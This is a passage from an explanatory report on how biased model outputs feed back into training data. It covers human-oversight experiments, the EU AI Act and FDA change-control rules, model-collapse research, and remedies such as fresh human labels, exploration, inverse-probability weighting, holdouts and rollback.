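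Some participants also saw an explanation with each recommendation, such as that the AI would have chosen the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people followed the AI. But in the last 20 pairs, participants' own choices shifted towards the AI's preferred sex if they hadn't seen explanations, and towards the other sex if they had. This analysis used only 130 people, about 30 in each version of the experiment, so the reversal needs confirmation. Either way, people who have worked with a biased model are a poor choice for labelling the outside test set.

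Professionals who were warned directly did no better. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone. Another had a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, with a warning from the researchers that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The rest had a "fair" model that ignored both characteristics.

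Participants were equally likely to follow the two models. The fair model reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias, partly because they overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

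Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested figures for companies' carbon emissions against tables from the companies' reports. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the rules for what counts as an emission to spot. A biased label is probably more like the last kind, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

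Results from the field are more encouraging. Even when Jobindex's recruiters chose from the model's list, they contacted a more balanced set of people than its top candidates (a ratio of 0.79, against 0.70). The people they then found and contacted by searching the database themselves had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest results, better than those of recruiters who ignored the list.

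Much of the recruiters' 0.04 advantage may come from differences between the vacancies. The model's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.70 over all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it, a difference of about 0.03. That difference can't explain why recruiters contacted a more balanced selection than the model had offered them for the same vacancies. Unlike participants in the experiments, though, they could search beyond the model's suggestions, and the screen hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

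The effect of human review on a training loop depends on how much independent judgement reaches the next dataset. Suppose reviewers approve every label but assess only a fifth of the cases themselves, accepting the model's suggestion for the rest. The organisation might record all the labels as human, but the human share in Taori and Hashimoto's formula would be 20%. The limit on amplification would then be five times the calibration error, rather than equal to it.

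### Arrangements that may help

A model's influence on reviewers is easier to monitor if they decide before they see its answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses this design in an experiment where workers classify images, see the AI's recommendation and can then change their choice. The paper points out that an employer that records only the final choice can't tell whether the AI influenced a worker who agreed with it. An employer that records both choices can count how often the advice changed someone's mind, and for which groups. The first choices can also supply labels that the current recommendation hasn't influenced.

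It is less clear whether judging first makes decisions less biased. In the face experiment, participants always answered before seeing the network's answer, but their first answers still drifted towards its bias over the session. This suggests that reviewers need time away from the model, or that an organisation should regularly bring in people who haven't used it. Recording both choices also lets an employer see which workers rely most on the AI, which could discourage workers from accepting good advice.

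In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%) because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. An organisation that wants to catch errors should therefore make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it, and expect some extra false alarms.

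Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training in which some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. Their choices of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The result is therefore weak support for a measure that many companies already use.

Better targeting could help reviewers find more biased decisions in limited time. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how biased each hiring decision was and ranks decisions from most to least biased by that estimate. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers picked decisions at random. The first 1% was enough to find half of the harmed candidates, and the next 4% added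 only about 5 percentage points, little better than random selection. A team that used the tool would still need random checks to find the kinds of harm it ranks too low.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. "High-risk" includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan.

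EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the Act as in force, but parts of it don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed several of them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15(4), feedback loops, and Article 14, human oversight: systems high-risk because of their use, such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
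| The same articles: systems high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, monitoring after release | 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date |
| Official guidance and a template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |

The monitoring duty in Article 72 is therefore legally in force. It will probably have little effect before December 2027, though, because the postponement covers both the rules that define a high-risk system and the main requirements providers must monitor it against.

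Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a hiring model released in 2027 could keep learning from its own decisions without coming under Article 15(4).

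Article 4a addresses Jobindex's problem of monitoring groups without data on who belongs to them. It lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. For most systems, the article permits this processing but doesn't require organisations to look for bias. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so a team that wants to track a gap for years should save each round's group rates before deleting the individual records.

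American rules on medical devices address changes to a model more directly. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device may need to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes an alternative in which the FDA authorises planned changes in advance, which may suit AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

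For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it twice a year. The plan could name the outside test set and require a minimum accuracy for each range of skin tones. The maker could then release an update that met every minimum, but not one that fell short for darker skin, even if its overall accuracy had improved. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can skip the plan and submit applications for significant changes instead.

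Little is known about how well either approach limits amplification. No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15(4), so its effect can't be measured before 2028. The FDA's approach is already in use, but a fair test would have to compare how error gaps between groups change over successive updates in devices with and without a plan.

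## Which changes to the data and to retraining slow or stop the amplification?

An organisation that finds a growing bias can change the labels, the choice of cases that produce a record, the weight of each record, the timing of retraining, or the model's output. Each remedy changes one link in the loop and usually leaves the others unchanged.

### Fresh human labels and random audits

A team adds outside data by drawing new cases at random in every round, having people label them without seeing the model's answer, and putting them in the training set. The main obstacle is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares training data for language models, budgets $13,000 for 10,000 human examples, or $1.30 each, and describes human examples as orders of magnitude more expensive than synthetic ones. If a model labels 40,000 new records in each round, adding 10,000 human-labeled records at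 that price would cost $13,000 a round and make people the source of a fifth of all the new labels. Adding 40,000 would cost $52,000 and raise that share to half. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, this increase lowers the limit on amplification from five times the calibration error to twice. Labels that need a doctor or a loan officer would presumably cost much more.

A cheaper option is a random audit, in which people relabel, say, 1,000 of the 40,000 records and the team compares their labels with the model's. If the model labelled 65% of the sample as nurses and people labelled 60% as nurses, the team can adjust the model's cut-off until the shares match. This corrects the overall share of nurses to within about 3 percentage points, but doesn't show which of the other 39,000 labels are wrong. The sample has to be random because reviewers who check only the cases with low confidence scores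 will miss the mistakes with high ones.

### Keeping the original records

Many teams already have outside data, in the form of records from before the model existed, and lose it by replacing old data with new. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much this matters. They trained small language models on simple children's stories for several rounds. In one version, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset. In the other, the researchers kept the original stories and all later ones, and added the new ones to the pile. (The "real" stories in this experiment came from OpenAI's models, so no human had written those either.)

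Models trained only on the latest synthetic stories became worse at predicting the original stories in every round, while models trained on the original stories plus all the synthetic ones so far stayed as good or improved slightly. Accumulating stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a third version with equally large datasets made up only of synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories prevented the decline.

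Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where it slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Rare features disappeared first, which is a concern for teams worried about minority groups.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. With replacement, the squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. With accumulation, it is the first model's error multiplied by

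1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error has grown tenfold with replacement and by 55% with accumulation. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, and squaring that tenth gives a hundredth.

This limit applies to random errors, which vary in direction from round to round, but not to a calibration error that always points the same way. Take the earlier example, in which 60% of the original labels are "nurse" and every model outputs "nurse" 5 points too often. If each round adds a batch of model labels as large as the original dataset, the first batch raises the share by 5/2 points, the second by 5/3 and the third by 5/4. These steps shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The share reaches 70% after ten rounds and 81% after a hundred, whereas with replacement it would reach 100% after eight. Accumulation therefore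 makes this kind of bias grow much more slowly, but capping it requires a continuing supply of human labels. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when estimation is biased, datasets must grow faster to keep retraining stable.

### What later work changed

Later research extended the accumulation result and found its limits. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) showed that the same constant holds for a broad family of statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can work even when the original data shrink to a tiny fraction of the total, if the model responds smoothly to changes in its data and meets some other conditions. They also designed models to fail by breaking these conditions. In one case, the first model fits very well but the second has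 a fixed chance of fitting poorly, even though all the original data are kept. They think that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately.

Accumulation alone also can't make a model better than the first one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that improvement requires fresh information from the real world. The paper also calculates the effect of fresh data on a simplified language model that trains on a new dataset of the same size each round. The squared error settles at 1.3 times its starting value if half of each dataset is fresh real data, and at about 5.3 times if a tenth is.

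Combining the two remedies works better. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a team that keeps all its data and collects some real data each round, without knowing which records are real. They prove that any constant share of real data, however small, eventually leads to the correct answer, but it can take very long. If models produce less than half of the new data, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, though from a higher level. If they produce 90%, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, more than anyone could collect. Their experiments with an image generator mostly agreed, except that with many generated pictures the improvement eventually stopped.

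*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that even a small constant share of synthetic data can leave an error that no amount of further data removes. But Turgeman and Tirer assume that the synthetic data improve as the model does, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that they differ from real data by a fixed amount, much like labels from a model with a constant calibration error. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same error floor when real and synthetic data are mixed, and proves that a simple two-stage training procedure avoids it.

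Evidence from larger language models is more reassuring for a single round. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that training on model-written paraphrases of existing text, mixed with natural text, didn't make models worse, but training on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often did. The experiments didn't test what would happen over ten rounds.

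### Outside data with the same bias

Human labels shift a loop towards the labellers' beliefs. Suppose the true share of nurses is 60%, but people label 70% of the pictures "nurse". If people supply half of the labels and the model's calibration error is still 5 points, the training share settles at 75%, compared with 65% if people had labelled correctly. If people supply all of the labels, the share falls only to 70%, however many labellers the team hires.

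*Strong Model Collapse* counts any data that deviate from the real distribution as synthetic, whoever produced them. Outside data therefore need to come from a source that doesn't share the error. For the health-care score, that meant replacing cost with a measure of illness, since cost records from another hospital would have repeated the mistake.

### Lending to people the model would refuse

More labels also can't help the taxi drivers in the earlier lending example. The lender needed 80% of a group to repay. It expected only 75% of taxi drivers to do so and refused them all, although 90% would have repaid. Exploration means approving some of the cases the model would refuse, to find out what happens.

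Suppose a lender earns $200 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $800 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. The lender approves 100 taxi drivers at random and then decides whether to lend to all 1,000 who apply each year.

| True repayment rate | Result of 100 trial loans | Yearly result of lending to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 gain | $100,000 gain |
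| 75%, as the lender expected | $5,000 loss | $50,000 loss |
| 50% | $30,000 loss | $300,000 loss |

If the lender's estimate is right, it will probably lose about $5,000 and go back to refusing taxi drivers. Even then, there is a 15% chance that the trial will look good enough to continue, but later defaults would reveal the mistake. If the true repayment rate is 90%, the lender gains $100,000 a year that it would otherwise never have known about. If the lender sees a one-in-five chance of this, it would come out well ahead on average within a year.

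The trial can mislead if it is too small. The lender can limit its losses by making the trial loans smaller, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

### Evidence from hiring

Random trials spend money on groups whose outcomes the model already predicts well. Li and colleagues tested a more selective method, called an upper confidence bound, in their replay of a company's hiring records. It ranks each applicant by the predicted chance of being hired plus a bonus for uncertainty. For example, a model might give one applicant a 30% chance with little uncertainty, and another a 25% chance that could plausibly be as high as 40%. A standard model would select the first applicant for an interview, while one using this method would select the second. The bonus shrinks as interviews reduce the uncertainty about similar applicants.

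| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviews per hire | 10 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. It still did far better than the recruiters, and it increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it. Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicant quality over time, and the exploring model learned about those changes more effectively than the standard model.

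These figures are estimates, and they don't show what would happen over many more rounds. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. The exploring model probably selected so many of them for interviews because it had little data on similar applicants. If so, their share of interviews should fall as the model learns.

### Who bears the risk of exploring

In hiring, exploration mostly takes up the company's staff time, and an unsuccessful applicant loses an afternoon. In lending, the borrowers share the risk. If the lender was right about taxi drivers, about 25 of the 100 trial borrowers default, and each of them ends up with a debt and a worse credit record. A court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk, and a police force that explored a neighbourhood would impose extra stops on its residents.

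Exploration is therefore easiest to justify where the person gets something they applied for and the organisation bears most of the loss. Even then, organisations may explore too little. If other lenders can see in the credit files that taxi drivers repay, they can compete for those customers without having paid for the trial.

### Counting rare records more

If a lender approves only a few people from a group, its records under-represent that group. Inverse-probability weighting can correct for this by giving more weight to records the lender was less likely to collect.

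Let p be the chance that the lender selects an applicant, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender counts each selected applicant's outcome as y/p and each unselected applicant's as zero. On average, an applicant then contributes

p × (y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y

which is what they would contribute if the lender had approved everybody. Suppose it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B:

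| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True repayment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Loans | 900 | 100 |
| Loans repaid | 630 | 90 |
| Weight of each loan | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Weighted number repaid | 700 | 900 |

Without weights, 720 of the 1,000 loans were repaid, or 72%. With weights, the figure is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%, which is the true average. (Ensign and colleagues' correction for patrol records does the same job by discarding records instead of weighting them.)

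If the lender never approves anyone from group B, their approval probability p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined, so weighting works only if the lender explores by approving some of them.

If approvals are rare but not absent, the method's estimates are right on average but unstable. With rates of 99% and 1%, the lender still has 1,000 records, but only ten are from group B, and each stands for 100 applicants. One extra default lowers the estimate for the whole group by 10 points. A standard formula for the effective number of records (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights) gives 360 for rates of 90% and 10%, but only 40 for rates of 99% and 1%. Teams often cap the largest weights to reduce this instability, but capping brings back some of the original bias.

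Weighting also goes wrong if the lender selected people for reasons that aren't in the data. If loan officers approved the taxi drivers who made a good impression in person, those borrowers would repay more often than the drivers they stand for. Li and colleagues used weighting to estimate the hiring rates in the table above, so those rates depend on the same assumption. They consider it plausible because recruiters saw little beyond the résumé data that the researchers had. Recruiters did see some extra details, such as the exact university rather than just its rank. The company assigned applicants to strict or lenient recruiters at random, which let the researchers check the assumption. Applicants who had passed a strict recruiter did no better in interviews than those who had passed a lenient one, which suggests that recruiters weren't acting on valuable information missing from the data.

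A team that explores at random avoids this problem because it knows each selection probability exactly. It just has to save each probability when it makes the decision, since working it out later is much harder.

### Retrain on a schedule, on evidence, or not at all

Retraining can correct for drift, a change in the world that makes an old model wrong, but it can also add another round of feedback. Which effect is larger depends mostly on who supplies the labels.

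Suppose the true share of nurses falls by one point a year from 60%, but the pictures look the same, so an old model's output doesn't change. As before, each model outputs "nurse" 5 points more often than the label appears in its training data. The table shows how far the output is from the truth if a company freezes its first model, or if it replaces the data and retrains every year.

| After | Frozen model | Yearly retraining, 20% human labels | Yearly retraining, only human labels |
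|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 points | 9.8 points | 5 points |
| 3 years | 8 points | 16.7 points | 5 points |
| 5 years | 10 points | 21.1 points | 5 points |
| 10 years | 15 points | 26.4 points | 5 points |

Here, retraining on mostly model-labelled data remains worse than freezing the model for more than two decades. If the true share fell by five points a year, retraining would become the better choice in the sixth year. Freezing therefore suits a stable environment, or a company that needs time to find better data. But a frozen model keeps making its existing errors, as Robodebt's fixed rule did.

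Another option is to retrain only when there is evidence of change. In this example, the company could keep checking the frozen model against fresh human labels and retrain on such labels once the error reaches 8 points. That would happen every three years, so the company would need a full training set a third as often as with yearly retraining. The evidence has to come from data outside the loop, because the model itself may have caused a change in the loop's own records. Retraining also has to wait until monitoring detects the change, which can take years for a small group.

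*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists some early signs in language models that a team could use as triggers: common words become more probable, phrases become less varied, and performance on rare subjects drops. These are signs of lost variety, so a team would still need to measure social bias separately.

### Holdouts in medicine

A medical model that works well can distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose that under ordinary care, 30% of patients with a certain pattern of test results develop a serious infection. A hospital's model flags patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, doctors treat them early, and only 10% develop the infection. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model estimates the risk at 10% and stops flagging such patients. Doctors then stop treating them early, the infection rate returns to 30%, and the next retrained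 model flags them again.

A holdout lets the hospital update the model without this problem. For a random 5% of patients, doctors make their decisions without seeing the score. If 2,000 patients a year have the pattern, about 100 are in the holdout, and about 30 of those become ill. The hospital uses these 100 patients to estimate the risk at near 30%, so it keeps flagging the pattern.

In the holdout, about 20 of the 100 patients become ill who would have stayed well if their doctors had seen the score. A smaller holdout would harm fewer people, but even with 100 patients the estimate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%, and with many fewer it might fall below the 20% threshold. The hospital can limit the harm by ending the holdout once it has enough cases. It could also avoid a holdout by recording who received early treatment and adjusting for that statistically, but like weighting,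 this works only if the records include the doctors' reasons for treating.

### Why restoring the old model isn't enough

A company that discovers a biased update can restore the previous model within minutes, but the biased model's labels may still be in the training data. Suppose the company began with 50,000 human-labelled records, 60% of them "nurse". It has since added 10,000 more human labels with the same share, and 40,000 from a faulty model that labelled 80% of cases "nurse". The whole dataset is now 68% "nurse". If the company restores its first model, the share of cases labelled "nurse" returns to 65%, but it rises to 73% when the model is next retrained on the whole dataset.

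To prevent this, the company has to remove the 40,000 records, which it can do only if it knows which ones they are. A provenance record, which is a note of each case's origin, therefore has to name the exact version of the model that influenced it. A full rollback then has three steps:

1. Restore the last model that passed its checks.
2. Remove or relabel every record that the faulty version influenced.
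3. Review the decisions that the faulty version made about people.

Removing the faulty labels doesn't undo the faulty version's selections. If that version refused a group for six months, the company has no records from the group for those months. To fill the gap, it would have to accept some people the model would refuse or collect outside data.

Quarantine reduces the need for a rollback. The company keeps new records that the model influenced in a separate store and adds them to the training data only after people have checked a random sample. The delay makes the training data less current. A small sample can also miss a small bias, so records that pass should still keep their provenance notes.

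Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as nearly impossible, but this applies to a loop that has lost its real data. A company that has kept its original records can train a new model on them, although those records may be out of date.

### Sorting records after the fact

A team without provenance records can try to detect model-written data with a classifier. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for the effect of this filtering. Suppose 20% of 100,000 texts are human-written, and the classifier wrongly discards 10% of the human texts and keeps 20% of the model's. That leaves 18,000 human texts and 16,000 model texts, which raises the human share from 20% to 53%. A classifier that guessed at random would halve the dataset and leave the human share at 20%.

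Detecting model-written text gets harder as models improve. If a model's texts overlap almost completely with human ones (a distance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), even the best possible detector that discards 10% of human texts must let through at least 80% of the model's. If 20% of the texts were human before filtering, that share rises to 22% at most. A detector could also introduce bias, for example by mistaking one group's writing for a model's more often than other groups'.

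Sorting real records from model-generated ones helps most when models produce most of the new data. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, with a million records and models producing 90% to 95% of the new ones, identifying the real records helped about as much as having 1,000 times as many of them. A team can get much of that benefit with little effort by noting each record's source when it arrives.

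### Correcting the output once, or in every round

A fairness constraint is a rule that the model's output must meet, such as selecting equally qualified people from two groups at the same rate. A team can apply the constraint once or in every round of retraining. How long a one-time correction lasts depends on what caused the bias.

In the "nurse" example with 20% human labels, each round passes on 80% of any change in the data. If the team removes 10 points of bias once, 8 points of that improvement remain after one round, 3.3 after five and 1.1 after ten. The calibration error keeps pushing the share up, so the correction fades. To keep the bias down, the team has to correct every model's output before it becomes training data.

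A difference outside the model can also bring the gap back. In the earlier example of loan terms, predictions widened the gap between groups A and B from 20 points to nearly 29. If the bank gives everyone equal terms for one round, the gap narrows to 20 points. The next model then learns the remaining difference and sets unequal terms again, and the gap returns to nearly 29. A permanent rule of equal terms would hold the gap at 20, since it removes only what the predictions added.

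If a rule makes the lender approve the taxi drivers for one year, by contrast, it learns that 90% repay and will keep lending to them after the rule ends. A single correction can therefore last if the bias persisted only because records were missing.

Constraints on selection rates also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that their exploring model chose better candidates than a standard model that had to meet a quota for each group. They point out that quotas often face legal challenges, or need information that companies can't always collect. A constraint can also fail by equalising the wrong thing, such as predicted costs in the health-care example.

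### When human curation backfires

People often choose which generated text and pictures go back into the training data, for example by posting only the pictures they like. This is called curation. Research that Zhang and colleagues build on shows that when a single model trains on its own output, curation gradually moves it towards what people prefer.

That includes preferences people may not know they have. Suppose half of a model's pictures of doctors show men. Users repeatedly choose between two pictures, and when one shows a man and the other a woman, they choose the man 55% of the time. If each new model trains only on the pictures chosen from the previous one, men's share rises to 52.5% after one round and 73% after ten.

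Zhang and colleagues prove that when two models train on each other's output, more curation can make a model worse even by its own users' standards. In an invented example, users of a caption-writing model choose accurate captions, which also tend to be short. Their choices add one point of accuracy and one of brevity in each round. An image model trains on these captions, and the caption model then trains on material from the image model. Through this exchange, half of the last round's brevity carries over but none of its accuracy gain does, and each point of the last round's brevity lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy is one point above its original level after the first round, 0.2 above after the second and 0.2 below after the third, and it settles 0.6 below, so a team that tested only the first round would miss the decline.

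Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same reversal, in which curation has a positive direct effect but a negative final effect. With the numbers they chose, however, repeated retraining would move away from that final state instead of settling on it. Their experiment with two image generators is better evidence. One generator's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers added 2,000 curated pictures to the first generator's training data in each round, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. The extra curation made that generator's output warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the other generator, but less warm in a setting where that share was larger.

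Curation is therefore safer when people select from their own model's output and the training data include little from models with different aims. The experiment was about colour, so it shows that a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often reversals affect social bias. A large share of real data also helps. Zhang and colleagues prove that, above a certain minimum share of real data, the final effect of synthetic data on a model's fit to its users grows at most in proportion to the amount of synthetic data.

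### Conditions and costs

| Remedy | Works if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels, random audits | The labellers don't share the bias | Payment for every round |
| Keeping original records | They are still accurate; a constant calibration error also needs fresh labels | Storage, and slower response to change |
| Exploration | The trial is large enough | Losses on bad cases, some of them borne by the people selected |
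| Inverse-probability weighting | Every group has some chance of selection, and the data include the reasons for it | Unstable estimates for rarely selected groups |
| Freezing the model | The world changes slowly | Existing errors continue and drift builds up |
| Retraining on evidence of change | Outside data supply both the evidence and the new labels | Continuous monitoring, and delay |
| Holdout | The team chooses cases at random | People in the holdout lose the model's benefits |
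| Provenance, quarantine and rollback | The team records sources from the start | Administration, and fewer or older records |
| Fairness constraint | It targets the right measure, and applies in every round if something keeps recreating the bias | Possible loss of accuracy, and legal limits |
| Human curation | The curators' preferences are sound, and other models have little influence | Staff or user time |
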